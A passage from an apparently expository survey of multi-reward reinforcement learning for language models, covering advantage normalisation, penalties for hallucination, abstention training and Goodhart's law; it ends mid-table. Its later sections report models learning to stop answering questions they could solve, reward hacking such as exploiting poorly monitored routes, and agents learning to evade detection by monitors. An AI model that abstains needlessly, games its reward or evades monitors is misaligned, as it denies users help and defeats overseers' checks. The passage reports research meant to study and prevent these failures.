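*GDPO* (Liu, Dong et al., 2026) describes the same loss of information for rewards in general. Suppose a model writes two answers, and each answer can earn two rewards of 1. If the first answer earns neither, GRPO gives the answers advantages of −0.71 and 0.71 whether the second earns one reward or both (using the *G* − 1 convention for the standard deviation). Liu and colleagues argue that earning both should produce a stronger signal.

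Their method, group reward-decoupled normalization policy optimization, has three steps:

1. For each reward separately, subtract the group's mean and divide by the group's standard deviation.
2. Multiply each result by a weight and add them up.
3. Normalise these sums across the whole training batch, so that adding more rewards doesn't make the updates larger.

Before the third step, the answer that earns both rewards now has an advantage of 1.41 instead of 0.71.

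GDPO can also distinguish answers with equal totals. Suppose only the first of four answers earns reward one, and only the second and third earn reward two. GRPO treats these three alike. GDPO, in the convention of the earlier examples, gives the first answer 0.73 and the other two 0.42, because reward one was rarer. *BalCapRL* (2026) proves that summing first always discards such differences, while separate normalisation generally doesn't. (It sometimes does. Liu and colleagues give an example with three answers, where one reward is 1, 1, 0 and the other is 0, 0, 1. They say that GDPO's advantages are not zero, but with equal weights the two normalised rewards cancel exactly.)

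They compared the methods on three tasks. In the first, small Qwen2.5 models learned to call software tools, with one reward for the right call and another for the right format. Over five runs of the 1.5-billion-parameter model, GDPO raised average accuracy from 30.2% to 32.8% and correct formatting from 76.3% to 80.7%. GRPO without the division by the standard deviation reached 29.3% accuracy but never produced the right format.

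The second task was competition mathematics with a limit of 4,000 tokens per answer. On AIME, a hard contest, DeepSeek-R1-1.5B reached 29.4% accuracy with GDPO, compared with 23.1% with GRPO, and 6.5% of its answers were overlong, compared with 10.8%. GDPO's advantage was smaller for larger models, and GRPO was slightly more accurate on several of the easier benchmarks. The third task added a reward for code that runs without errors. With all three rewards, code from the two methods passed about the same share of tests, but GDPO produced fewer bugs and fewer overlong answers.

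### Putting the asymmetry back

GDPO protects the task signal by removing the scale of every reward, including scale the designer chose deliberately. In the example with four combinations, success and violation each create a gap of 2 before the batch step, whether the penalty is 1 or 10. Suppose one in four answers to one prompt contains a mildly rude remark with a penalty of 0.1, and one in four answers to another prompt gives dangerous instructions with a penalty of 10. Both violations score −1.73 on the harm term. Under GRPO, the difference in penalty size still affects the scores when success varies within the group.

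The designer can restore the difference through the weights in the second step, because they apply after the normalisation, but this brings back part of the original problem. If every group in the batch contains the four combinations and harm has a weight of 10, the batch step reduces the gap for success to 0.20, the same as under GRPO. However, the batch step divides every group by the same number, so the training signal for the task is no longer weaker on prompts with violations than on prompts without them. The rude remark and the dangerous instructions also still share one weight. To weight them differently, the designer would need separate harm terms.

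Adjusting reward weights may not work if one reward is much easier to earn than another. In the mathematics task, models earned the full length reward within about 100 steps, while correctness fell. For a 7-billion-parameter model, lowering the weight on length from 1 to 0.75 or 0.5 changed the share of overlong AIME answers by at most 1.3 percentage points. Only a weight of 0.25 had a clear effect.

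Liu and colleagues had more success with a condition, paying the length reward only if the answer was also correct. These are the AIME results for the same model:

| Length reward | Method | Accuracy | Overlong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | – | 55.4% | 85.6% |
| For any short answer | GRPO | 50.2% | 2.1% |
| | GDPO | 53.1% | 0.2% |
| For short, correct answers | GRPO | 53.3% | 29.2% |
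| | GDPO | 57.7% | 12.3% |

With the condition in place, lowering the weight loosened the length limit steadily, so the weights began to work as intended. A designer who cares most about preventing harm could similarly give the helpfulness reward only for safe answers, which resembles the thresholded orderings described earlier.

Constraints are another way to set priorities. On school mathematics problems, Girgis and colleagues found that GDPO trained a 7-billion-parameter model to write short answers, averaging 127 tokens, of which 76.8% were correct. Their method also normalises each term separately but treats correctness as a constraint with a multiplier. With this method, answers averaged 257 tokens and 88.7% were correct. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a set of practical lessons with training logs, likewise recommends making secondary rewards conditional on correctness, after four GDPO-style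 runs failed. At least one of those failures was partly caused by a memory error, so the logs are weak evidence against GDPO.

### CorrGRPO

Hu, Jing and colleagues (2026), in *CorrGRPO*, keep the designer's scales and change only the number that GRPO divides by. For two rewards with standard deviations σ₁ and σ₂ and correlation ρ, GRPO divides by the square root of

$$\sigma_1^2 + \sigma_2^2 + 2\sigma_1\sigma_2\rho$$

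so a reward with a large scale dominates. CorrGRPO replaces both standard deviations with 1, which leaves 2 + 2ρ. The division is then smaller when the rewards conflict and larger when they overlap, whatever their scales.

Success and violation are uncorrelated in the four-combination example, so CorrGRPO divides by √2. The table compares the gaps that each method creates, with GDPO at equal weights and before its batch step:

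| Method | Success, penalty 1 | Violation, penalty 1 | Success, penalty 10 | Violation, penalty 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 1.41 | 1.41 | 0.20 | 1.99 |
| Subtracting the mean only | 1 | 1 | 1 | 10 |
| GDPO | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| CorrGRPO | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.71 | 7.07 |

Under CorrGRPO, a larger penalty has a larger effect without weakening the task signal, so squaring a violation matters again. But asymmetric penalties can produce extreme advantages. If every successful answer in a group breaks a rule and every failed one is clean, the correlation ρ is −1 and the divisor is almost zero. This is harmless when the success reward and the penalty are the same size, because they cancel and all totals are equal. With a penalty of 10, the totals differ by 9, and the published code would turn that difference into advantages of about ±4,500. A designer would need to cap the advantages or set a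 minimum divisor.

In code generation with seven rewards, CorrGRPO had the highest average score at all four model sizes. With the largest model, 24.1% of CorrGRPO's programs passed every test on held-out problems from the training benchmark, compared with 16.2% for GDPO and 15.8% for GRPO.

Hu and colleagues also trained agents to complete tasks while resisting malicious instructions hidden in tool outputs, with a reward of 1 for each. On a separate benchmark, a 7-billion-parameter model that was not under attack completed 64.8% of ordinary tasks before this training, 30.0% after training with GRPO and 59.8% after training with CorrGRPO. A score combining usefulness and security was 47.9% for CorrGRPO and 31.4% for GRPO. They didn't test GDPO on this task. Both rewards had the same range, so the result provides little evidence about penalties on a much larger scale.

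### When a tiny reward takes over

Dividing by the group's standard deviation can also magnify a term that the designer meant to be negligible. If every answer in a group fails the task, they all share the same task reward *C*, and the only differences come from an extra term *s<sub>i</sub>* with weight λ. The advantage is then

$$\frac{(C+\lambda s_i)-(C+\lambda \bar s)}{\lambda\sigma_s} = \frac{s_i-\bar s}{\sigma_s}$$

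The weight cancels, just as the penalty did in the first example. *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* (Wang, 2026) shows how much damage this can do. Wang trained Qwen3 models on ALFWorld, a text game of household tasks, with a reward of 10 for success. The models also predicted features of their next observation and received 0.1 times the change in their prediction accuracy at each step. These rewards add up to at most 0.1 per episode, but they lack the usual guarantee of potential-based shaping because the potential depends on the model's own predictions. The algorithm also normalised individual steps instead of episode totals.

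Early in training most groups failed completely, so the prediction reward supplied most of the signal. The models learned to stay in situations they could predict perfectly. Prediction accuracy reached 100%, episodes ran to the 50-step limit, and success fell to zero or nearly zero at all three model sizes. Reducing the weight from 0.1 to 0.03 or 0.01 didn't prevent the collapse. These are final test results for the 4-billion-parameter model:

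| Rewards | Normalisation | Success |
|---|---|---|
| Task only | GRPO | 42.9% |
| Task and prediction | GRPO | 0.7% |
| Task and prediction | GRPO, skipping groups where all fail | 40.7% |
| Task and prediction | Each reward separately, as in GDPO | 27.9% |
| Task and prediction | Subtracting the mean only | 52.9% |
| Task only | Subtracting the mean only | 57.9% |

PPO, RLOO and REINFORCE++, three other training algorithms that don't divide by the spread within a group, also avoided the collapse. REINFORCE++ does divide by the spread of the whole batch, so the collapse seems to come from dividing within the group. GiGPO, which forms its groups differently but keeps that division, collapsed. Most of these comparisons are based on a single run.

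Magnification alone wasn't enough to cause a collapse. Every run, including the healthy ones, had a penalty of 0.1 for invalid actions, which GRPO magnified in the same way. When Wang replaced the prediction reward with random noise of similar size, success fell to about 23% but not to zero. The prediction reward was worse because the model could keep earning it without doing the task. A small penalty for long answers could be dangerous for the same reason, since a model that fails every hard problem can still learn to give shorter wrong answers.

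Hu, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *LightningRL*, rewarded a model for accuracy and speed. If all answers to a prompt were wrong, they differed only in speed, so the researchers discarded prompts with no correct answers. Gwak and Ritter (2026), in *Self-Improvement with Auxiliary Rewards*, note that the weight of an extra reward approximately cancels in groups where all answers agree, yet their extra reward improved average accuracy by about two percentage points. They trained for only two passes over 30 problems, which left little time for a model to exploit the extra reward.

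The same effect occurs with harm scores when all answers are safe. If a classifier gives four harmless answers harm probabilities of 0.010, 0.011, 0.012 and 0.013, and they are otherwise equal, GRPO turns these meaningless differences into advantages from 1.34 to −1.34. *RAGEN-2* (2026) proves that the noise in an update grows as the spread of rewards shrinks, and *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) found that removing the division by the standard deviation helped with dense, noisy rewards. A rectified penalty also avoids this problem, because it gives all four answers a penalty of zero.

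## Penalties for wrong answers and misplaced confidence

Language models sometimes state plausible falsehoods, called *hallucinations*, instead of admitting that they don't know. A designer can treat each wrong answer as a violation and penalise it. The size of the penalty determines how sure an ideal model should be before it answers. Training doesn't always produce that ideal model, and a harsh penalty can teach a model to stop answering even questions it would get right.

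### When answering pays

Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0 and a wrong answer loses *L* points. (Abstaining here means admitting ignorance, which is different from refusing a harmful request.) If the model has a chance *q* of being right, its expected score for answering is

$$q - L(1-q)$$

This is above zero only if *q* is greater than *L*/(1 + *L*). To set the threshold at a chosen level *t*, the designer therefore needs a penalty of

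$$L = \frac{t}{1-t}$$

| Penalty | Answer only if the chance of being right exceeds | Expected score at a 70% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0.7 |
| 1 | 50% | 0.4 |
| 3 | 75% | −0.2 |
| 9 | 90% | −2.0 |

When wrong answers carry no penalty, guessing always has a higher expected score than abstaining. A random guess at a stranger's birthday has an expected score of 1/365, compared with zero for abstaining.

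Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, argue that this is why hallucinations persist. They examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine grade answers only as right or wrong. A model that always guesses will outscore an otherwise identical model that admits uncertainty, and developers choose between models partly by these scores. Kalai and colleagues propose stating a threshold and its penalty in each question. (They give the penalty for 75% as 2, but their formula gives 3.)

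### Objections to the incentive argument

A model may guess because it lacks the knowledge or because its training rewarded it for not abstaining. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) points out that Kalai and colleagues name both causes but don't separate them empirically.

A later test suggests that stating the penalty isn't enough. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, gave 4,326 factual questions to Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. Each question came with a stated credit for abstaining, which has the same effect as a penalty for errors. The models abstained more as the penalty rose, but they were still overconfident. At penalties of 3 and 9, all four scored below zero, which is worse than never answering.

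The three categories are also crude. A biography with one wrong date and a biography with twenty both count as wrong, and a vague reply such as "sometime in autumn" is neither a full answer nor an abstention. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge both problems.

OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* points out that hallucinations are avoidable because a model can abstain when uncertain. But a model that always abstains never hallucinates either, so a low hallucination rate is only impressive if the model still answers most of the questions it could get right.

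### Linear and squared penalties on confidence

A model can instead answer every question and state how confident it is. Let *c* be the stated confidence. The error is 1 − *c* if the answer is right and *c* if it is wrong, so the expected absolute error is

$$q(1-c) + (1-q)c = q + (1-2q)\,c$$

This is a straight line in *c*, so its lowest point is at one end. At a true chance of 70%, it equals 0.7 − 0.4*c*, and the model does best by claiming 100%. The expected squared error is

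$$q(1-c)^2 + (1-q)c^2 = (c-q)^2 + q(1-q)$$

which is lowest when *c* equals *q*.

| Stated confidence | Expected absolute error | Expected squared error |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 70% | 0.42 | 0.21 |
| 90% | 0.34 | 0.25 |
| 100% | 0.30 | 0.30 |

The linear penalty, or absolute error, pushes confidence to an extreme, just as it pushed the delivery robot to full speed or none. The squared penalty is called the *Brier score*. Unlike absolute error, it is what statisticians call a *proper* scoring rule, meaning that stating the true chance gives the best expected score.

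*On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) makes this criticism of a recent method that penalises the absolute difference between a model's confidence and a smoothed measure of its accuracy. The smoothing may matter, though, because if the measure were the share of right answers over many attempts, it would be close to 70%, and so would the best confidence to state.

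### RLCR

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, combined the Brier score with the usual reward for a right answer. Their method is called RLCR, for reinforcement learning with calibration rewards. With *y* = 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the reward is

$$R = y - (c-y)^2$$

If a model states its true chance *q* of being right, its expected reward under RLCR is *q* − *q*(1 − *q*) = *q*², so it also gains by choosing the answer most likely to be right. The Brier score alone doesn't ensure this. A model that has a 30% chance of being right and says so gets an expected score of −0.21, while a deliberately wrong answer with zero confidence scores 0. Under RLCR, the expected rewards are 0.09 for the honest attempt and 0 for the deliberately wrong answer.

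Damani and colleagues show that not every proper rule would work here. A logarithmic penalty is proper but has no upper limit. If it replaced the Brier score, a model would get a higher expected reward by deliberately answering wrong whenever its chance of being right was below about 65%.

They trained Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, which require facts from more than one paragraph, and removed some of the necessary paragraphs so that the model would often be unsure. The calibration error in the table is the average gap between stated confidence and the share of answers that were right:

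| Training | HotpotQA accuracy | HotpotQA calibration error | Accuracy on six other datasets | Calibration error on six other datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Reward for right answers | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| The same, plus a separate confidence classifier | 63.0% | 0.07 | 53.9% | 0.24 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

On HotpotQA, RLCR was about one point less accurate than ordinary training but much better calibrated. Asking the ordinary model to reason about its uncertainty reduced its calibration error only from 0.37 to 0.34, so most of the improvement came from the reward. In a separate run on mathematics, RLCR was about as accurate as ordinary training (72.7% compared with 72.9%) and reduced the calibration error from 0.26 to 0.10.

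An RLCR model never abstains during training, so it can't learn to abstain needlessly. But someone who discards its low-confidence answers will still lose some correct ones. Its error of 0.21 on unfamiliar tasks is also large.

### TruthRL

Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *TruthRL*, trained models to abstain, with rewards of 1 for a right answer, 0 for abstaining and −1 for a wrong answer. By the formula above, this sets the threshold at 50%. They trained on CRAG, a set of factual questions, and tested on CRAG and three other datasets. These are the averages when the models could consult retrieved documents:

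| Model | Training | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3.1-8B | None | 37.7% | 54.1% | 8.2% |
| | R-Tuning | 40.1% | 48.8% | 11.1% |
| | Abstaining counts as wrong | 52.2% | 47.7% | 0.1% |
| | TruthRL | 44.4% | 18.8% | 36.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | None | 38.6% | 46.5% | 14.9% |
| | R-Tuning | 37.7% | 35.6% | 26.7% |
| | Abstaining counts as wrong | 47.9% | 50.1% | 2.0% |
| | TruthRL | 37.6% | 14.6% | 47.8% |

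R-Tuning trains a model on examples, with "I don't know" as the correct response to any question it got wrong in all 256 attempts.

Training Llama with TruthRL instead of the reward that treats abstaining as wrong lowered the share of right answers by 7.8 points and the share of wrong answers by 28.9 points. This is a good trade if a wrong answer does at least 0.27 times as much harm as a right one does good. Some of the right answers were probably lost to needless abstentions, and others may have been lucky guesses.

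Needless abstention shows more clearly in a test on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The original Llama model solved 83.0% of them. After R-Tuning, it abstained on 91.3% and solved only 2.4%. After TruthRL, it abstained on 2.7% and solved 84.6%. Neither method had trained the model on mathematics.

Wei and colleagues also tried abstention rewards of −0.5, 0 and 0.5, which correspond to confidence thresholds of 25%, 50% and 75%. On CRAG, abstentions rose from 15.4% to 24.0% to 33.7%, and wrong answers fell from 26.9% to 19.4% to 15.8%. They prefer a reward of 0 because it gave the largest difference between the percentages of right and wrong answers, but this measure gives abstentions no value. If an abstention is worth half a right answer, the model trained with 0.5 scores 51.6 and the one trained with 0 scores 49.2.

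### One model for many thresholds

TruthRL fixes the threshold during training, whereas Kalai and colleagues' proposal needs a model that can follow any threshold given in the prompt. An earlier method, Explicit Risk Thresholding, trained a model on randomly chosen thresholds, but the model's behaviour hardly changed with the threshold. In *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets*, He, He and colleagues (2026) attribute this to GRPO's normalisation, which cancelled the effect of the penalty's size in most groups of answers.

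Their method, RLEC, omits the division by the group's standard deviation. Without this division, the penalties at high thresholds, which can be 9 or more, can dominate training. He and colleagues therefore multiply all rewards for a question by (1 − *t*)<sup>*b*</sup> and raise *b* from 0 to 1 during training. At a threshold of 90%, the rewards for right and wrong answers shrink from 1 and −9 to 0.1 and −0.9. Their ratio stays the same, so the threshold doesn't change.

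In tests of Qwen3-4B on eight benchmarks, abstentions rose from about 19% to 49% as the threshold in the prompt rose from 10% to 90%. Accuracy on the questions it answered rose from about 68% to 81%, short of the 90% target. It did worst on obscure facts. When the prompt required an answer to every question, it was right 57.4% of the time, compared with 58.2% for a model trained only to answer correctly, so it had lost little ability.

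He and colleagues compared this with RLCR, discarding any RLCR answer whose stated confidence was below the threshold. They used a score that rewards right answers and penalises wrong ones according to the threshold. RLCR scored higher with the 4-billion-parameter model (0.235 against 0.214), but RLEC scored higher with a 30-billion-parameter model (0.261 against 0.236). The two methods are closely related, since RLCR's reward equals twice this score averaged over all thresholds.

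### When the model stops answering

*Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* (Che, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) shows how a harsh penalty for wrong answers can make a model stop answering. Suppose the model has a 90% chance of being right on half of its questions and a 20% chance on the rest. With a penalty of 4.5, it should answer only when its chance of being right is above about 82%, which means only the easy half. Answering gains an average of 0.45 points on an easy question and loses 3.4 on a hard one, so answering everything loses about 1.5 points per question.

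A model that can't yet reliably tell the questions it would get right from those it would get wrong can improve its score quickly by answering less often. Once it almost never answers, training produces almost no examples of answers that earn a positive reward. The penalty for drifting from the original model doesn't correct this, because it weakens along with the reward signal. Average reward rises towards zero throughout, so the training curve looks like progress.

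Che and colleagues observed this in Qwen2.5-1.5B. On 500 held-out questions that the model could usually answer, its median probability of answering fell from 1.000 to at most 0.008 within ten training steps in all three runs. When forced to answer, it was still right 94% to 97% of the time. When they removed the reward signal from the hard training questions, the median stayed at 1.000. A 7-billion-parameter model also collapsed and recovered only after more than 6,000 steps. Ordinary training may be less vulnerable, because the researchers had chosen training questions on which answering everything would lose points, and the model had to choose between answering and refusing with its first token.

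The effect of a penalty also depends on how fast the model learns. *Honesty Is a Race* (2026) tested the same small model on GSM8K, where its initial accuracy was 70.1%, so answering everything would break even at a penalty of 2.34. A penalty 25% higher raised the break-even accuracy to 75%, but the model still answered 94% of problems because its accuracy soon passed that threshold. A penalty four times the break-even value raised the threshold to 90%. Accuracy reached only 77% to 80%, and the model had stopped answering by step 80, even though it could probably have solved some of those problems more than 90% of the time.

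*KARL* (2026) describes a similar "abstention trap" early in training, when many groups contain only wrong answers and abstentions. Any reward that ranks abstaining above being wrong then favours abstention before the model has found the right answers. One remedy, which *To Answer or to Abstain* (2026) uses for search agents, is to lower the reward for abstaining when the agents abstain too often and raise it when they abstain too rarely.

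Che and colleagues prefer to have the model answer every question in training, reward it for accurate confidence, and apply the threshold only when the model is in use. Their reward resembles RLCR's but gives correctness twice the weight of the Brier score. With equal weights, the expected reward is *q*², which is almost flat near zero, so the model gains little from improving on questions it nearly always gets wrong. With the new reward, the share of questions the small model would answer rose from 47% to about 80%, and its accuracy rose from 43% to 69%.

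### Choosing a threshold for the use

The appropriate threshold depends on how much harm an error would do. Kalai and colleagues contrast an invented meaning for an acronym, which does little harm, with a false claim about how much weight a lift can carry. They also say that overstating the lift's capacity is worse than making a small mistake when helping a student study.

The threshold also depends on what happens after the model abstains. If abstaining is worth *a* points, answering pays only when

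$$q > \frac{L+a}{1+L}$$

With a penalty of 1 for a wrong answer, the confidence threshold for answering is 50% if abstaining leaves the user with nothing, and 75% if the question goes to a colleague whose help is worth half a right answer. *Knowing When to Quit* (2026) uses the reward for abstaining to represent how useful the fallback is.

A company that uses one model for both study help and lift safety could train it with RLCR and apply a different confidence threshold to each use. But the RLCR model that He and colleagues tested gave confidence scores only in steps of 0.1, so thresholds of 91% and 99% would accept the same answers, though the difference could matter a great deal for lift safety.

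## When the alignment term measures the wrong thing

A penalty depends on a measurement of harm, and a policy can sometimes lower the measurement without doing less harm. A steeper penalty increases the reward for doing so. Some researchers expect an agent with several objectives to be less prone to this problem than an agent with one. The closest test so far showed that an easy objective can instead displace a hard one.

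### Harm and recorded harm

Suppose sensors in the building count what the delivery robot breaks, but they cover one route poorly. On that route the robot delivers ten parcels per shift and breaks four things, and the sensors record only one of the breakages. The last two columns subtract a penalty for recorded breakages from the number of parcels:

| Policy | Parcels | Breakages | Recorded | Linear, weight 1 | Squared, weight 1 |
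|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | 6 | 0 | 0 | 6 | 6 |
| Brisk | 9 | 2 | 2 | 7 | 5 |
| Reckless | 14 | 4 | 4 | 10 | −2 |
| Poorly covered route | 10 | 4 | 1 | 9 | 9 |

Under the linear penalty, the reckless policy scores highest. If the designer squares the penalty, the policy that takes the poorly covered route scores highest instead. The robot then causes as much breakage as before and delivers fewer parcels, but the change looks like a success because recorded breakages fall from four to one.

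If the sensors miss *u* out of *v* breakages, the robot avoids a linear penalty of *wu*. Under a squared penalty of weight μ, it avoids

$$\mu\big(v^2-(v-u)^2\big) = \mu\,(2uv-u^2)$$

If the robot causes four breakages and three of them are missed, then with a weight of 1 it avoids 3 points under the linear penalty and 15 under the squared one.

A larger weight can still help if the sensors record at least one breakage. The poorly covered route has one recorded breakage, so the careful policy beats it at any weight above 4. If the sensors recorded no breakages on that route, it would score 10 at every weight.

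The monitor may also catch violations only some of the time. If a violation earns *g* points and the monitor catches it with probability *p*, a penalty of *L* deters it only if *pL* is larger than *g*. Doubling the penalty doesn't help if the policy also learns to halve the chance of detection. In *Reward Optimization Favors Undetected Violations and Motivated Reasoning*, Baum (2026) analyses these incentives for AI agents and concludes that more training can make the agents less safe, because they get better at avoiding the monitor.

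### Goodhart's law

*Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) explains *Goodhart's law* as the observation that a measure stops being reliable once someone uses it as a target. Reinforcement learning researchers often call the measure a *proxy* because it stands in for what the designer wants.

Selection is part of the explanation. Suppose a policy's proxy score is its true value plus an error. An algorithm that searches for the highest score will tend to find policies with large errors in their favour. According to *Take Goodhart Seriously*, the damage depends on whether extreme errors are more common than extreme true values. If extreme errors are less common, the highest-scoring policies are usually good, and optimising the proxy remains useful. As they become more common, further optimisation stops helping and can eventually make the true outcome worse.

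*The Veto Variable* (2026) describes a 2023 experiment in which Gao, Schulman and Hilton trained agents against a learned model of human preferences. The score from this model kept rising, while "true" performance peaked and then fell. The researchers measured "true" performance with another fixed reward model rather than human judgments, so the size of the effect may differ in practice.

*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) proves that a sufficiently capable agent that maximises a proxy will cause a catastrophe, unless the proxy contains an astronomical amount of information about the true reward. The paper also proves that even a proxy with little information can be useful if the designer limits the agent's capabilities enough, but this helps little if the aim is to build a more capable agent.

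A proxy can also leave out a harm. *A Vocabulary for Multi-Agent Automated Research Systems* (2026) describes a proof by Wang and Huang that an agent optimising a finite set of measures must put too little effort into the qualities those measures omit. A designer might therefore add more measures.

### Several objectives, none allowed to dominate

Smith and colleagues gave a version of this idea as one motivation for SFELLA and their other curved functions. If the measures are somewhat uncorrelated and the function prevents any of them from dominating, no single measure should come under too much pressure. They did not test this and left it to future work.

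Compared with a plain sum, SFELLA and ELA make it less rewarding to exploit a performance measure but more rewarding to exploit an alignment measure. Suppose a fault in the parcel counter lets the robot raise its performance score from 0 to 100. This adds 100 to a plain sum, but only 4.6 under SFELLA and less than 1 under ELA. If the robot instead erases a violation of 3 from the record, it adds 3 to a plain sum and about 19 under SFELLA or ELA.

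Li, Woo and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Reward Hacking*, studied what happens when a rule treats several rewards alike. In their simplest model, an agent chooses between a behaviour that favours a hard reward, such as a correct answer, and one that favours an easy reward, such as a short answer. Each reward is 0 or 1. The easy behaviour always earns the easy reward, and it earns the hard one too with probability η. The hard behaviour also earns both with probability η. Otherwise it earns only the hard reward with probability ρ, or nothing. If *f* is the rule that combines the rewards, the easy behaviour's advantage in expected reward is

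$$(1-\eta)(1-\rho)\,\big(f(1,0)-f(0,0)\big)$$

With η = 0.1, ρ = 0.9 and a plain sum, the hard behaviour is correct 91% of the time and the easy one 10% of the time. Yet the easy behaviour has the higher expected reward, 1.10 compared with 1.01. Li and colleagues prove that an idealised version of GRPO then converges to the easy behaviour from any starting point.

The theorem covers every rule for combining rewards that treats them alike, never gives a lower result when a reward rises, and gives more for one success than for none. Sums of SFELLA or ELA values meet these conditions, so using a curve to keep one reward from dominating doesn't help in this model. A strict minimum fails the last condition because it gives nothing for a single success. But under a strict minimum both behaviours have an expected reward of η, so the agent has no reason to prefer the correct one.

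Experiments on mathematics and programming showed the same problem. When Li and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B with equal rewards for correctness and brevity, the model solved only 22.0% of problems in at least one of four attempts. When they gave the brevity reward only for correct answers, it solved 58.1%, and its answers were still 44% shorter than after training for correctness alone. Reducing the weight on the extra reward delayed the collapse but didn't prevent it, and a weight that was safe for one model size failed at another.

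Brevity is easy to measure accurately, so adding objectives can cause a failure even when none of the measures is faulty. The remedy of making one reward conditional on another also needs care when the alignment term is faulty. If the robot earns points for parcels only on shifts without a recorded breakage, its whole reward depends on the sensors, and it gains more when they miss a breakage. To choose which reward the others depend on, Li and colleagues train briefly on each reward alone and pick the one that changes the policy least. They picked correctness this way in every setting they tested, but they didn't test the method on measures of harm.

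### Preparing for the worst plausible reward

A designer who has only one proxy can still allow for its errors. Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, start from a *reference policy* whose behaviour the designer already accepts. They assume that the proxy and the true reward have a correlation of *r* in the situations this policy visits. Many possible rewards fit that assumption, and the agent maximises its return under the worst of them. The problem reduces to

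$$\max_\pi \; r\,\mathbb{E}_\pi[\hat R]-\sqrt{1-r^2}\,\sqrt{\chi^2(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})-\mathbb{E}_\pi[\hat R]^2}$$

Here *R̂* is the proxy, rescaled to have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 under the reference policy, and χ² measures how differently the new and reference policies distribute their time over states and actions. Suppose *r* is 0.6 and a new policy raises the proxy by 1. If χ² is 1.25, the objective is 0.6 − 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.2. If χ² is 2, it is 0.6 − 0.8 × 1 = −0.2. The same proxy gain counts as an improvement only if the new policy stays close enough to the reference policy.

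Liu and colleagues compared this max-min method with ORPO, an earlier method that maximises the proxy minus a penalty for moving away from the reference policy. In their Traffic task the proxy rewards speed, while the true reward depends on commuting time. In Pandemic the proxy leaves out a political cost. The other tasks are controlling blood glucose, watering tomatoes in a gridworld and training a language model. A score of 0 in this table matches the reference policy:

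| Task | True reward, ORPO | True reward, max-min | Worst case, ORPO | Worst case, max-min |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | 16.91 | 12.70 | −19,600 | −268 |
| Pandemic | −1.04 | 1.25 | −5,310,000 | −63 |
| Glucose | 6,000 | 6,300 | −27.5 | −1.7 |
| Tomato | 6.28 | 4.56 | −1.51 | −1.37 |
| Language model | 8.30 | 5.38 | −1.84 | −0.10 |

The max-min method trains directly for the worst case, so its lead in the last two columns is unsurprising. Its true reward was higher than ORPO's in two tasks and lower in three. The clearest benefit was in Pandemic, where ORPO did worse than the reference policy. The comparison of true rewards is biased towards ORPO, because it uses the strength setting that gave ORPO the best true reward, and a designer wouldn't know which setting that was.

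The max-min method depends heavily on the assumed correlation. When Liu and colleagues tried values from 0.1 to 0.8 in Traffic, only 0.3 and 0.4 gave a policy that beat the reference on true reward. They chose 0.3 because it gave the best worst-case return, a criterion a designer can apply without knowing the true reward.

These experiments support some caution about relying on a single proxy. They don't test Smith and colleagues' claim, because the agent considers many hypothetical rewards but never receives several separate measures.

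### A capped reward and a reset action

Capping a reward limits what an agent can gain by exploiting it, which is one of the arguments for set-points. Metoyer (2026), in *Satisfied, Not Solving*, tested whether a cap is enough. In DoorKey, a small gridworld, the agent has to pick up a key, unlock a door and reach a goal within 640 steps. Besides a reward of up to 1 for reaching the goal, it has three needs, which it relieves by seeing new views, picking up objects, and opening or closing doors. Each need *h* lies between 0 and 1, starts at 0.5 and grows over time. The agent earns the reduction in the sum of squared needs:

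$$D(h)=\sum_{k=1}^{3}h_k^2,\qquad r_t=D(h_t)-D(h_{t+1})$$

As with potential-based shaping, the intermediate terms cancel when the rewards are added up. The total is *D* at the start minus *D* at the end, so it can't exceed 3 × 0.5² = 0.75.

Metoyer then gave the agent an action that reset all three needs to zero. With this action, agents trained with PPO learned the task in 2 of 80 runs, compared with 71 of 80 without it. In KeyCorridor, another gridworld, they learned the task in 0 of 20 runs with the action and 20 of 20 without it. In one DoorKey setting, agents solved the task in 1 of 20 runs with the needs reward and a reset action, compared with 11 of 20 with the task reward alone.

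The reward did not favour this behaviour. An agent that never reaches the goal can earn at most 0.75. Metoyer checked 200 layouts of each gridworld and found that an agent could always earn at least 1.46 by solving the task and using the reset once or twice. The trained DoorKey agents earned about 0.7.

The agents' choices remained close to random, and they had not become fixated on the reset action either. They used it on 6% to 27% of steps, compared with 14% for a uniformly random policy. Metoyer suggests an explanation but did not test it. A random policy uses the reset about 91 times in a full episode, which already collects nearly all of the capped reward. That leaves the agent to learn mostly from the timing of the reset, and these frequent small rewards may obscure the rare reward for reaching the goal.

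The cap removed any incentive to give up the task, but the training algorithm still failed to learn it. The policy learned from a bounded reward can therefore be very different from the policy that maximizes that reward.

Agents sometimes exploited the needs reward even without a reset action. When needs grew by 1/30 per step in DoorKey, 18 of 20 agents kept dropping the key and picking it up again. At a growth rate of 1/20, agents that did this received a negative total needs reward because their other needs stayed near the maximum. The behaviour appeared only when PPO normalised its advantages, and it did not last in KeyCorridor.

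Charging the agent for each reset solved the problem in the one setting where Metoyer tried it:

| Cost per reset | Runs that solved the task | Steps spent on the reset (median) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 of 20 | 6.1% |
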